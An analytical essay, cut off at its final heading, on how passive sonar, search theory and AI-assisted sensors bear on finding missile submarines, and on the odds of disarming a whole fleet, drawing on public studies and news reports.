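Whether a passive sonar detects a submarine depends on a simple sum. In words, the source level, minus the transmission loss, minus the noise level, plus the array gain, must exceed the detection threshold. In symbols:

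SL − TL − NL + AG > DT

All five terms are in decibels:

- SL, the source level, is how loud the submarine is, measured as if from one metre away.
- TL, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the sonar.
- NL, the noise level, is the background noise at the sonar.
- AG, the array gain, is the advantage of combining many microphones so that they favour sound from one direction.
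- DT, the detection threshold, is how far the signal must stand out before the operator or computer reports a submarine.

Gilli and colleagues include the benefit of better signal processing as a separate term. Subtracting it from the detection threshold instead gives the same answer.

Suppose a submarine radiates 110 dB, the background noise is 70 dB, the array adds 20 dB and the threshold is 5 dB. The sonar can then detect the submarine if the transmission loss is no more than 110 − 70 + 20 − 5 = 55 dB. If the sound spreads evenly in all directions (spherical spreading), the loss is 20 × log₁₀(r), where r is the distance in metres. The loss reaches 55 dB at about 560 metres. If better processing gains another 5 dB, the maximum loss rises to 60 dB and the range increases to 1 kilometre.

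The table applies the same sum to louder and quieter submarines, using the public estimates of their noise.

| Submarine | Source level | Tolerable loss | Detection range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, 1970s | 160 dB | 105 dB | about 180 km |
| Chinese, upper estimate | 120 dB | 65 dB | 1.8 km |
| Russian, recent | 110 dB | 55 dB | 560 m |
| American, recent | 95 dB | 40 dB | 100 m |

These ranges are only illustrative. Spherical spreading is a reasonable approximation over short distances in deep water, but ducts and convergence zones can carry sound much farther, and shadow zones can cut it off sooner. Larger arrays also increase detection range, which is one reason the Chinese estimates for the Miyako Strait are longer.

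The table still shows why listening worked so well against early Soviet submarines and works much less well now. The detection range falls to a tenth each time a submarine gets 20 dB quieter or the background noise rises by 20 dB. A gain of 5 dB increases any of these ranges by almost 80%, but for the American submarine that is only an increase from 100 metres to 180.

A searcher could use more microphones, but the benefit grows slowly. In ideal conditions, an array needs about 100 microphones for a gain of 20 dB and 10,000 for 40 dB. The gain is smaller in real conditions because the water distorts the sound slightly differently on its way to each end of a long array, so the signals no longer match. The array also has to fit on a vessel or trail behind it.

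Submarine designers face diminishing returns too. *France's New Submarine Will Be Even Quieter Than The Ocean* reports that the officer in charge of France's next missile submarines said they might be quieter than the ocean. In the example, a submarine radiating 70 dB, the same as the background, could be heard only from less than 6 metres away. Making it quieter would achieve little, and its owner would do better to worry about active sonar.

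### Missed submarines and false alarms

An operator can simply lower the detection threshold in the equation, but background noise fluctuates, so a lower threshold makes it more likely that noise alone will set off an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but makes it more likely that a real submarine will go unnoticed.

False alarms become a serious problem because a sonar repeatedly checks many directions and frequencies, and each check requires a decision about whether a submarine is present. Stefanick estimates that searching a large, noisy area involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour. At a million decisions an hour, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 produces 100 false alarms an hour. If the sonar also detects one real submarine in that hour, fewer than 1% of the alarms will be genuine.

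The table shows what a searcher gives up to get rid of the false alarms. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the noise follows a bell curve and that the stronger signal raises the reading by five standard deviations and the weaker one by four. A standard deviation is the typical size of a random fluctuation.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms at a million decisions an hour | Chance of detecting the stronger signal | Chance of detecting the weaker signal |
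|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 an hour | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in a million | 1 an hour | 60% | 23% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 every 100 hours | 27% | 5% |

Reducing false alarms from 100 an hour to one lowers the chance of detecting the weaker signal from 61% to 23%. These figures assume that background noise follows a bell curve. Detection in the real ocean is probably harder, because passing ships and whales can make sounds that resemble a submarine's.

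Listening for longer helps because random noise tends to average out, while a steady signal does not. In the example, listening four times as long would double the strength of each signal relative to the fluctuations, and the sonar would detect both almost every time at any of these thresholds. But the submarine moves and the path of the sound changes as the water does, which limits how long a sonar can usefully add up the signal. Gilli and colleagues note that losing only a few decibels can reduce the chance of detection from 90% to 50%.

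### How long a search takes

Even a perfect sensor detects a submarine only when it comes within range. If the submarine stayed still, a searcher could cover the ocean in parallel strips, like someone mowing a lawn, and would be sure to find it by the end. A moving submarine may cross into a strip that the searcher has already covered. Analysts therefore treat the search as random and calculate the probability of at least one encounter:

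P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A)

W is the sweep width, which is twice the detection range because the sensor covers both sides of its path. The other variables are the searcher's speed v, the time spent searching t, and the area A in which the submarine might be. The product Wvt is the total area the searcher has swept. When this equals A, the probability of detection is only 63%, because the searcher has swept some places more than once and missed others. Reaching 95% takes three times as long.

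A searcher with a detection range of 1 kilometre has a sweep width of 2 kilometres, so at 10 kilometres an hour it sweeps 20 square kilometres an hour. In 10 million square kilometres of open ocean, it would need 500,000 hours, or about 57 years, for a 63% chance of encountering a particular submarine. A thousand searchers would need about three weeks. In a bastion of 100,000 square kilometres, a little larger than China's Bohai Gulf, ten searchers would also need about three weeks for the same chance.

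| | Open ocean (10 million km²) | Small bastion (100,000 km²) |
|---|---|---|
| One searcher, 63% chance | 57 years | 7 months |
| One searcher, 95% chance | 171 years | 21 months |
| Searchers needed for a 63% chance in three weeks | 1,000 | 10 |

The search time is inversely proportional to the detection range. Without the 5 dB gained from better processing in the sonar example, the range would be 560 metres and searching the open ocean would take about 100 years instead of 57. A tenfold increase in range would shorten the 57 years to less than six.

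Real bastions are usually larger than the one in the table. Stefanick assumes that Russia's patrol areas total about 3 million square kilometres, as do China's. He also assumes a much longer detection range of 10 kilometres. In his example, five missile submarines each patrol a separate region of 600,000 square kilometres, and two American attack submarines search each region at 10 kilometres an hour. If the missile submarines stayed still, a methodical search would find them in 63 days. If they moved at random, each pair of searchers would need about 180 days for a 95% chance of finding its target. Stefanick considers even this estimate too favourable to the searchers, because in his example they know which region each submarine is in and nobody tries to stop them.

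Vanguard and Le Triomphant probably collided in 2009 because both navies favoured the same waters. According to the formula, two submarines wandering at random through 10 million square kilometres at 10 kilometres an hour would pass within 100 metres of each other about once in 570 years on average, even if they always kept to the same depth. John Large, a nuclear engineer, told The Irish Times that navies often used the same "nesting grounds". An enemy that learned where these were could search a much smaller area.

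### What the search formula leaves out

If a submarine's crew hears a searcher first, they can move away, slow down or go to a depth where sound paths make the submarine harder to detect. Active sonar gives the crew plenty of warning, and a noisy drone may too.

False alarms slow the search because someone has to check them. The delay depends on the number of false alarms per hour of searching multiplied by the time each takes to check. Stefanick notes that they matter little if checking adds far less than an hour to each hour of searching. At 100 false alarms an hour, however, spending just one minute on each would add 100 minutes to every hour of searching, and the 57-year search would take about 150 years. If the searcher had to approach each contact for a closer look, it would have almost no time left to search.

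The thousand searchers would also need enough energy to last the whole search. A Chinese study of a large underwater drone with an improved power source estimated that it could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, but only 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour. A drone searching for three weeks at 10 kilometres an hour would cover about 5,000 kilometres, not counting the journey out and back. A navy would therefore need at least two such drones, and probably more, to fill each of the thousand places in the search. A nuclear-powered attack submarine can search for months, but the United States has only about 50 of them, and it would also need them for other missions in a war.

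Finding a submarine is of little use to an attacker that loses contact before it is ready to strike. If a missile submarine moves at only 5 kilometres an hour, then a day after the last contact it could be anywhere within a circle of about 45,000 square kilometres. After a week the circle covers 2.2 million square kilometres, and the searcher knows little more about the submarine's position than it did before the contact. To keep contact, the searcher has to follow close behind without being heard, which is harder with passive sonar if the searcher is no quieter or faster than its target.

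The formula also leaves out some advantages the searcher may have. It assumes that the missile submarine is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, but an attack submarine can wait outside a naval base and try to follow a missile submarine as it leaves, which would make a search unnecessary. Fixed sensors in a narrow strait can also detect a submarine passing through. The long search times therefore apply best to a submarine that has reached the open ocean without being followed.

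### What a warmer ocean may do to detection ranges

Temperature affects the path of sound, so climate change will alter the range at which sonar can detect a submarine. Gilli and colleagues compared average conditions in 1970–1999 with a simulation of 2070–2099 that assumed very high greenhouse gas emissions. They calculated detection ranges for a passive sonar that could still detect a submarine after its sound had weakened by 80 dB. If sound spread spherically, this sonar's range would be 10 kilometres everywhere.

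| Area | Depth of submarine | Longest range, 1970–1999 | Longest range, 2070–2099 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, beyond the Bay of Biscay | 100 m | about 10 km | almost 100 km |
| Atlantic, beyond the Bay of Biscay | 200 m | 60 km | less than 20 km |
| Atlantic, beyond the Bay of Biscay | 300 m | 35 km | less than 20 km |
| Greenland Sea | 300 m | 60 km | just over 20 km |
| Sea of Japan | 100 m | 10 km | about 45 km |

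In most of the cases studied, submarines became harder to detect. If the detection range falls from 60 kilometres to 20, a searcher needs three times as long to cover the same area. In the Philippine Sea, detection ranges were already short and fell by 20% to 30%.

The exceptions were submarines near the surface. Beyond the Bay of Biscay, a submarine at 100 metres became much easier to detect, so its captain would probably stay deeper and would take a greater risk when coming up to communicate. In the Sea of Japan, the change could expose North Korea's submarines, which are noisy and probably cannot dive very deep.

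The simulation varied only the water's temperature and salinity. It held everything else constant, including background noise, the loudness of submarines and the quality of sonar. Changes in any of these could matter more by the end of the century. The results are also long-term averages for deep water, and conditions on a particular day may be very different. In the South China Sea, where China operates some of its missile submarines, Gilli and colleagues found no significant change.

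## What AI adds to submarine detection

AI might help a navy recognise weaker signals, dismiss false alarms faster, combine reports from different sensors, estimate where to search, and operate more search vessels than it has crews for. It might also let the navy use sensors whose data have so far been too confusing to rely on. It cannot change how much sound a submarine makes or how far that sound travels.

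Eli Sanchez, a nuclear security researcher at MIT, compared these possibilities in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (*International Security*, 2026). Sanchez found that only one of the technologies in the debate, AI that processes the sound from passive sonar, would improve detection, and that its advances were "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

### Recognising a vessel by its sound

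A ship's engines and propeller repeat the same motions many times a second, which produces steady tones and rhythms. Sonar operators look for these in a spectrogram, an image that shows how strong the sound is at each pitch over time. Researchers now use labelled recordings to train neural networks to classify vessels from the same images. The network takes a few seconds of sound and returns a probability for each type of vessel.

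Stefanick reports that such networks can beat older methods at particular tasks if they have enough training data, and that the best ones also use knowledge of ocean physics. But the published systems still perform worse when the signal is weak relative to background noise, as it is when a submarine is far away.

Until recently the public test scores were also too flattering. Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, assembled 2,460 hours of sound from 4,218 vessels that had passed within 2 kilometres of underwater microphones near Vancouver. They played five-second clips to a network, which had to choose between a cargo ship, a tanker, a tug, a passenger ship and no ship at all. Their best model was right 66.5% of the time when it had never heard the ships before, against 20% for random guessing. When the same ships appeared in both the training and the test recordings, it scored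 82.6%, because it could partly memorise individual ships. The same type of model showed the same weakness on two older collections:

| Collection of recordings | Accuracy when training and test share ships | Accuracy on unfamiliar ships |
|---|---|---|
| UniqueShip | 82.6% | 66.5% |
| DeepShip | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| VTUAD | 88.8% | 41.6% |

More training data would raise the score, but slowly. Doubling the number of ships in the data added about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound from the same ships added only about one. If each doubling of ships kept adding 2.5 points, raising the score from 66.5% to 90% would take recordings of about two million ships, far more than the world's merchant fleets contain. There are so few missile submarines that a navy has little data to train on.

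A navy may, however, already have recordings of a submarine and want to recognise it on another day. *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested this with merchant vessels, using part of a 4,521-hour collection of sound recordings from six stations off western Canada. Its models identified the right vessel just over 53% of the time and ranked it in their top five almost 69% of the time.

Recognising ships is harder for a model in waters it was not trained on. *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (2026) describes a test in which models trained on Canadian recordings had to recognise passenger ships off Spain. The conventional networks failed badly, but a model adapted from one trained on human speech did better. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) notes that accuracy can be near-perfect when the training and test conditions are identical, but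 drops by ten percentage points or more when the distance or seabed depth changes.

All of these vessels were on the surface, and none was trying to hide. A large merchant ship radiates roughly 180 dB, about ten million times the sound power of a 110 dB submarine. The scores are therefore better evidence of how well the software works in unfamiliar conditions than of how well it would detect a submarine.

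### How much a better algorithm could extend the range

Navies do not publish how many decibels better software has gained them. The table shows the effect of various gains, using the earlier example of a 110 dB submarine that a sonar could detect from 560 metres. The last column gives the time a single searcher would need for a 63% chance of encountering the submarine in 10 million square kilometres of open ocean.

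| Gain from software | Detection range | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 560 m | 100 years |
| 3 dB | 790 m | 72 years |
| 10 dB | 1.8 km | 32 years |
| 20 dB | 5.6 km | 10 years |
| 40 dB | 56 km | 1 year |

A gain of 3 dB would be valuable in a fight between two submarines, but it would hardly change the odds in an ocean-wide search. To change those odds, an algorithm would have to recognise a signal a hundredth as strong as before, or weaker. Engineers already have methods close to the mathematical optimum for steady, random noise, so AI can improve detection only a little there. It can help more where the noise comes from passing ships and whales, because a network can learn what these sound like.

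This may make AI more useful for dealing with false alarms than for extending range. In the previous section, spending a minute on each of 100 false alarms an hour stretched a 57-year search to about 150 years. If software correctly dismissed 90 of the 100, the search would take about 67 years. If it also wrongly dismissed one real submarine in ten, the search would take about 74 years, still about half as long as without the software.

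### A sonar that operators can retrain in minutes

In July 2026, during the Rim of the Pacific exercise (RIMPAC) near Hawaii, the US Navy tested a system designed to learn unfamiliar sounds quickly. Helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating devices that pick up underwater sound and transmit it by radio. Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX software analysed the sound and helped the crews identify targets. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that when a new target turned up, operators labelled its sound, retrained the model and sent a small update back to the aircraft over an encrypted link.

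Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, says that retraining takes less than five minutes and that a crew can monitor eight buoys at once, twice as many as before. This could let a crew search up to twice the area in the same time, but each buoy would still have to be close enough to pick up the submarine. Retraining also depends on someone noticing the new sound and labelling it correctly, which is easier in an exercise than in a war.

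### Combining many sensors

Sidharth Kaushal, a naval analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, thinks submarine hunters already have good enough sensors. In Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024), he argued that they struggle instead with data too plentiful and messy for people to sort through. AI could help by checking whether several weak signals come from the same object.

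Suppose a navy divides a sea into 10,000 squares, one of which contains a submarine. A sensor raises an alarm half the time when a submarine is present and 1% of the time when none is. After one alarm, the chance that the submarine is in that square is 0.5%. If a second, independent sensor also raises an alarm there, the chance rises to 20%, and with a third it reaches 93%. David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, relies on this effect when he argues that AI can turn a set of minor anomalies into a confident detection.

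However, all three sensors would detect a real submarine only one time in eight. The calculation also fails if the sensors are not independent. A fishing boat, or a decoy built for the purpose, could easily set off both a microphone and a radar.

The software must also match reports from different times and places, as in Geist's example of the trucks, and link them into a track. A few false alarms that happen to lie in a line can look just like a submarine's path. Stefanick cites theoretical work that found tracking can fail completely when false alarms are too dense, even with unlimited computing power.

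Software finds weak signals more easily if it can examine the raw data from all the sensors together, rather than just the alarms each sensor raises. But the raw data must first reach the computer. A seabed cable can carry it, while an underwater drone has to rely mostly on sound, which carries little information and may reveal the drone's position. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, quoted in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), said "basic problems of physics" limit how far, how fast and how much anyone can communicate with such a drone.

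### The study that gave submarines a 5% chance

In a Chinese simulation, only one submarine in 20 escaped a hunt directed by AI. The engineer Meng Hao and colleagues at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute published the paper in August 2025, and Chen reported on it for the *South China Morning Post* in *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*. The system would use data from helicopter-dropped sonobuoys, underwater sensors and radar, along with the temperature and salinity of the water. It would keep updating its estimate of the submarine's position and change the search accordingly, whereas older methods follow a fixed pattern.

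A figure like this means little without the size of the area and the number of searchers. According to the search formula in the previous section, a submarine has a 5% chance of escaping if the searchers sweep three times the area it could be in. Suppose that a group of helicopters can sweep 3,000 square kilometres before they have to stop:

| Area in which the submarine might be | Chance that it escapes |
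|---|---|
| 1,000 km² | 5% |
| 10,000 km² | 74% |
| 100,000 km² | 97% |

Helicopters that could be deadly to a submarine that had just revealed its position could, with the same software, be almost useless against one that had not. An adaptive search would do better than this formula predicts, but it could not adapt until it had made contact.

The result also depends on what data the sensors are assumed to have. Edward Black and Kaushal, cited by Asia Times, point out that a 5% survival rate would require a layered network of active and passive sensors, and presumably extensive data on the sounds of the target submarines. China may be able to set up such a network near its own coast, but getting that data on American missile submarines would be much harder. RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* adds that publications sympathetic to Beijing regularly promote unverified claims of technological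 progress.

In a simulation, the programmers decide how loud the submarine is, how its sound travels and what its captain will try. Software can do very well in the simulation by learning those choices, much as the networks in the UniqueShip tests did well by memorising ships. The Chinese work may be reasonable evidence that an adaptive search beats a fixed one, but nobody has shown that the system can find a real submarine whose crew is trying to evade it. Still, the German report on the study, heise's *Only 5 percent chance of escape*, described the system as "capable of detecting and tracking even camouflaged military submarines".

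### Predicting where a submarine will go

Stupples expects AI to learn how submarines navigate and avoid detection, and then to forecast where they are likely to be. He compares this to meteorology's move from observing the weather to predicting it. The AI would use past tracks, ocean conditions, and the positions of ports and straits to map the probability of a submarine being in each area.

Even a rough map of a submarine's likely location would be valuable. Suppose a submarine is somewhere in a 10-million-square-kilometre ocean, and software could identify a tenth of that area with a 60% chance of containing it. A thousand searchers, each with a detection range of 1 kilometre, would have about a 38% chance of encountering the submarine within two days if they concentrated on that tenth, compared with about 10% if they spread out over the whole ocean.

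Meteorologists, however, can check their forecasts every day, while a navy seldom finds out where a foreign missile submarine has been. The United States learned a good deal by following Soviet boats, but the CIA judged in 1972 that the Soviet Navy probably thought trailing Western missile submarines was "risky and unworkable", in a declassified report quoted by Stefanick. Russia and China are therefore unlikely to have many tracks of American submarines for an algorithm to learn from. Unlike the weather, a navy can also try to thwart predictions. If it suspected its patrols had become predictable, it could choose routes at random, like the general in Fearon's coin-toss example.

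Prediction should work better in a bastion or near a port, where the coast and water depth limit where a captain can go. It should also work better where navies favour certain waters, as Britain and France probably did in 2009.

### Drones as searchers

A navy that could never field a thousand crewed submarines might be able to field a thousand underwater drones. AI makes this more practical because it can do the work of a crew. A drone far from home has to avoid reefs and fishing nets, cope with tides and currents, and decide how to respond to a suspicious sound, mostly without human direction.

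In early 2025, Stefanick expected this degree of autonomy to take a long time to mature. AI agents have improved quickly since then, so he may have been too cautious, but his other objections apply however good the drone's software is. Drones have limited energy, and their machinery makes noise that interferes with their own sonar and makes them easier to detect. A diesel engine extends their range but is loud. A drone with a small nuclear reactor would need the same expensive quieting as a full-sized submarine and might cost nearly as much.

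Following a submarine is harder still, because a drone would have to hand over to another before its energy ran out. Nobody could predict where, so the replacements would have to be spread across the whole patrol area. Stefanick assumes the drones can signal to one another over 10 kilometres. Placing one every 10 kilometres across 10 million square kilometres takes 100,000 drones, not counting those in transit or under repair. Signals that carried 30 kilometres would cut the number to about 11,000, but they would have to be louder, and the submarine could probably detect even the 10-kilometre signals.

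Surface drones can carry more fuel and communicate by satellite. Stupples notes that Sea Hunter, an uncrewed US Navy vessel, has followed a diesel-electric submarine for extended periods without human intervention. But following a submarine is a different task from finding one. Surface drones are also easy to see on radar, so they would not last long in a defended bastion during a war.

The United States, at least, has been slow to build these machines. O'Connor reports that Boeing's Orca, a very large underwater drone, is about five years late, and that the Manta Ray, a drone from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, should be operational in about a decade. Michael Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who testified before a US congressional commission, thinks China could easily take the lead in fielding new undersea technology because it has more industrial capacity and is more willing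 to deploy imperfect systems. He expects Chinese underwater drones to be a growing problem for the US Navy mainly in narrow areas such as the Taiwan Strait.

Kaushal, quoted in The Times' *Future of the Royal Navy*, warned that large drones meant to help Britain's attack submarines could make the submarines easier to detect when operating alongside them.

### Magnetic sensors

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Aircraft have long carried magnetometers to detect this distortion, usually to confirm the position of a submarine they have already found by sound. The range is about 1 kilometre, according to Stefanick, including both the aircraft's height above the water and the submarine's depth. The electric field around the hull is weaker and detectable only from tens of metres away.

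Quantum magnetometers, which measure a magnetic field by its effect on atoms, are much more sensitive. Some people claim these sensors could detect a missile submarine from 6 kilometres away, and Stupples writes that in theory the range could be tens of kilometres, especially if swarms of drones carried them. But a magnetic signal weakens with the cube of the distance, so it is 216 times weaker at 6 kilometres than at 1 kilometre, and 27,000 times weaker at 30 kilometres.

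At that level, the sensor also picks up natural variations from rocks, waves and solar activity, and a more sensitive instrument measures those more accurately too. Sanchez concludes in *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* that quantum sensors do not address the current limits on detection. AI could help subtract some of the natural background, particularly in a small area that a navy had mapped in detail. Stefanick writes that decoys would easily deceive very sensitive magnetometers, and thinks these instruments would be most useful to a state defending its own bastion.

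### Radar and lasers in space

A moving submarine stirs up the water behind it, and some of that disturbance can spread to the surface. Satellites can sometimes detect the resulting pattern with synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes received along the satellite's path into a detailed image. AI could search thousands of these images for patterns too faint for a person to notice.

The United States and the Soviet Union worked hard on detecting submarines by their wakes from the 1970s, and Chinese researchers are still publishing on it. In a Chinese simulation that Stefanick quotes, a wake could be identified under favourable conditions, but the chance fell sharply if the submarine was slow or deep, or if the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually slow and deep. Ships' wakes and natural waves inside the ocean also produce patterns, so a more sensitive algorithm would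 raise more false alarms. Stefanick thinks radar on aircraft or drones could be more useful to China against American attack submarines in shallow seas, where they have to stay near the surface.

Lasers do penetrate the water, though only its upper layers. A Chinese scientific project called Guanlan, which proposes to study the ocean with lasers on satellites, attracted attention because its scientists described it as a step towards a "transparent ocean". Stefanick worked out roughly what detecting a submarine this way would take:

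1. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7,000 metres a second.
2. To get three pulses onto a submarine 10 metres wide, it must fire about 2,000 times a second.
3. Each pulse needs about 1 joule of energy for a detectable reflection, so the laser needs about 2 kilowatts.

That is a powerful laser but a conceivable one, since laser weapons start at around 10 kilowatts. However, it would search only a narrow strip. If each pulse lit a spot 10 metres across, the satellite would take about four and a half years to cover 10 million square kilometres once. Widening the strip to 10 kilometres would require a thousand times as much power, or about 2 megawatts. Clouds would also block the beam, and they cover 50% to 80% of the Taiwan Strait. AI might learn to distinguish a submarine from other objects of the same size, but it could not make up for light that never returned to the satellite.

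### Cables as microphones

Sound slightly stretches and squeezes the glass fibres in an undersea cable. In a method called distributed acoustic sensing, an instrument at one end of the cable can send light down a fibre and measure these changes from the light that scatters back. Software then has to distinguish a vessel from waves, earthquakes and the movement of the cable itself, a task well suited to AI. Stupples writes that a single transoceanic cable could in effect act as a huge underwater microphone and, in principle, detect a submarine crossing an ocean.

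Standard instruments can read only about the first 100 kilometres of a cable, because the light fades and the amplifiers in long cables are not built to pass the scattered light back. Research may overcome this limit. Distance is a more basic problem. Much of the open ocean is about 4 kilometres deep, so a submarine at a depth of 300 metres would pass more than 3 kilometres above a cable on the seabed. In the earlier example, a sonar could detect a recent Russian submarine from only 560 metres. A cable would need a considerably longer range than that sonar to detect even a submarine directly overhead.

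Cables are a more plausible threat in shallow water or across a strait that submarines have to use. Sanchez says that advanced acoustic sensors in general, like quantum sensors, do not address the present limits on detection.

### Will the oceans become transparent?

Sanchez used unclassified research to estimate roughly whether each kind of sensor could plausibly come within about a factor of ten of what a search would need. Lasers and satellites failed this test because they would require advances far beyond what looks plausible in the foreseeable future. Sanchez judges it "highly unlikely" that a threat to missile submarines will materialise in the coming decades.

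Bruce Jones and David Victor similarly concluded in Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) that the laws of physics, for now, keep the seas far from transparent. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), they were responding to the idea that AI would make it hard to hide underwater, as it has on land through networks of connected sensors and weapons. Jones and Victor expect stealth to matter more than connectivity underwater because devices communicate poorly there.

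Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a well-known earlier forecast, *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), a report from the Australian National University. They judged that science and technology were "likely", which they defined as a probability of 75%, and in some respects "very likely", to make the oceans transparent by the 2050s. Williams, a member of the team, described their method in a separate article, *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020). They divided the question into a hierarchy of smaller ones, judged what the evidence implied for each and how far to trust it, and combined the judgements with a technique called subjective logic.

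Williams admits that the model is subjective and sees the ability of others to inspect and change it as an advantage. The main difficulty is that a panel can correctly predict that sensors will improve a great deal but be wrong about whether they will be good enough to search an ocean. For example, a laser a hundred times better than today's might still be useless for that.

Stupples suggests a bolder date, writing in 2025 that the oceans may become as transparent to sensors by the 2030s as the skies became to radar in the twentieth century. He calls this "technically ambitious" for now, because temperature, salinity and the shape of the seabed all distort the signals, but he believes these obstacles shrink with every improvement in AI and computing. That is reasonable for problems of interpretation, such as working out which path a sound has taken, but much less convincing for physical limits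 such as the strength of a magnetic field or the distance that light travels through water.

On the open ocean, the sceptics have the better case, because they compare the size of each proposed improvement with the size of the problem. Their case is weakest on future AI. Sanchez judged the algorithms by what researchers had demonstrated in public. Pimpale argues that much more capable AI might also help engineers design and build sensors and drones far more cheaply. Money and energy limit a search by thousands of drones, as does physics. But even cheap drones would need to detect a quiet submarine at a useful distance, which still depends mostly on how much of its sound reaches them.

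### The Chinese and British networks

China is building the most ambitious publicly known submarine detection network. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe its "Transparent Ocean" strategy as five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space, intended to track submarines continuously over vast areas. They regard a joint exercise with Russia near Vladivostok in August 2025 as an early demonstration because the two navies shared ocean data and the tracks of aircraft and vessels in real time. Chinese state media said the aim was to leave deep-diving submarines with nowhere to hide. Sharing data in a planned exercise is useful, but it does not show how many submarines the network would find.

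For now, the network's location means that it does more to protect China's own missile submarines than to threaten American ones. Andrew Erickson (2026), a specialist on the Chinese navy, told the same congressional commission that China was developing layered detection within the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, but that its antisubmarine forces remained much more limited beyond it. In a war over Taiwan, American attack submarines would have to operate inside the chain, but missile submarines would not need to because their missiles can fly more than 7,000 kilometres.

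Britain is developing its own network, Atlantic Bastion, to link underwater and surface drones with warships and aircraft, using AI to help interpret the data. The drones are meant to hunt Russian submarines deep in the Atlantic, according to Euronews' *Robotokkal vadásznának a britek orosz tengeralattjárókra az Atlanti-óceán mélyén* (2026). The network is meant to protect undersea cables, Atlantic sea routes and Britain's nuclear weapons. Detecting a Russian submarine trying to follow Britain's one patrolling missile submarine would be especially valuable.

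### What navies keep secret

Researchers label the recordings in collections such as UniqueShip using the identity and position that merchant ships broadcast by radio. Missile submarines don't broadcast this information, and the best recordings of them belong to navies, which also know how well their own sonars and algorithms work. A classified model trained on decades of submarine recordings could be much better than anything in the public tests. It could also be disappointing, and the navy would have good reason to hide either result.

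Independent experts cannot easily supply the missing information. Stefanick has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, but the US Defense Department reviewed his article before publication, so it presumably contains nothing the department wanted to keep secret.

Government spending is modest, indirect evidence that missile submarines are still hard to find. The United States ranks its new missile submarines above every other naval construction programme, and Russia and China are still investing in theirs. Navies can test their best sensors against their own submarines, and if those submarines had proved easy to find, governments would have reason to spend the money on other weapons. But these programmes have strong political support and take decades, so they might continue even if the submarines had become easier to find. Spending also would not reflect a breakthrough that a rival had kept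 secret.

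## From finding one submarine to disarming a fleet

Detecting a missile submarine is only the first step toward disarming its owner. The attacker also has to identify what it has found, work out its position, keep contact, and have a weapon within reach when the order to attack comes. It has to do this for every missile submarine at sea and destroy them all at nearly the same moment, because any submarine that escapes can retaliate.

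### From a faint contact to a target

A contact may be a missile submarine, an attack submarine, another country's boat or a decoy. Stefanick notes that merchant ship noise in the South China Sea makes missile submarines harder to tell from attack submarines. The attacker also needs to know how many boats to look for. It can photograph naval bases from space and assume that any submarine missing from port is at sea, but photographs from 2020 appear to show a Chinese submarine entering an underground base on Hainan. Because a missing submarine could be hidden in such a base, an attacker that had found five boats could not easily tell whether a sixth was at sea.

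A submarine soon moves away from where it was detected, so the attacker has to keep finding it again or follow it with a vessel that can keep up without being heard. Several slower vessels could combine their bearings, but they would have to signal to one another, which might reveal their presence.

Suppose each follower keeps contact with its submarine for 30 days on average and then takes three days to find it again. Each follower is in contact 91% of the time, and five followers are all in contact at once 62% of the time. An attacker in peacetime could wait for a day when all five are in contact. But if finding the submarine again takes 60 days, about the average in Stefanick's example of two attack submarines searching a known region, all five are in contact only 0.4% of the time.

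The attacks must then happen at almost the same time, because the sound of an explosion can travel 1,500 kilometres underwater in about 17 minutes, and a crew that heard it would be much harder to surprise. Most radio signals do not reach a deeply submerged submarine, so the followers may have to either come nearer the surface to receive the order or attack at a time set in advance.

### How the chances multiply across a fleet

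Let k be the attacker's chance of destroying any one boat and n the number of boats at sea. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is k to the power n.

| Boats at sea | Chance of destroying all if k = 90% | Chance of destroying all if k = 99% | k needed for a 99% chance of destroying all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 81% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 99.8% |
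| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99.9% |

Even if the attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each boat, which would be an extraordinary achievement, at least one of five boats at sea would survive 41% of the time. The chance of destroying each boat, k, is the product of the chances of identifying it, locating it, keeping contact, attacking on time and destroying it. If each of these five steps has a 95% chance of success, k is only 77%, and the chance of destroying all five boats is 28%. For k to reach 99.8%, each step would have to succeed 99.96% of the time.

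No navy could confirm a figure like that. To be 95% confident that k was at least 99.8%, it would need about 1,500 realistic trials without one failure. It could practise against its own submarines, but not against the enemy's boats and captains.

The outcomes may not be independent, which can help or hurt the attacker. Suppose the whole attack depends on a stolen patrol plan that has a 90% chance of being accurate. The attacker then destroys either all five boats or none, so its chance of complete success is 90% instead of 59%, but it also has a 10% chance of facing all five. An AI classifier could create the same all-or-nothing risk. If one network classifies every contact, a decoy that works against it once may work every time.

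The chances of destroying each boat can also depend on one another in ways that favour the defender. An attacker with too few hunters may catch four boats only by neglecting the fifth. Its chance of destroying all five could then be as low as 50%, even with the same 90% chance against each boat. Failing to strike all the boats at once also helps the defender. If the attacker has a 99% chance against the first boat, but the explosion alerts the other four and cuts its chance against each of them to 90%, its chance of destroying all five is 65%.

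### What one surviving submarine could do

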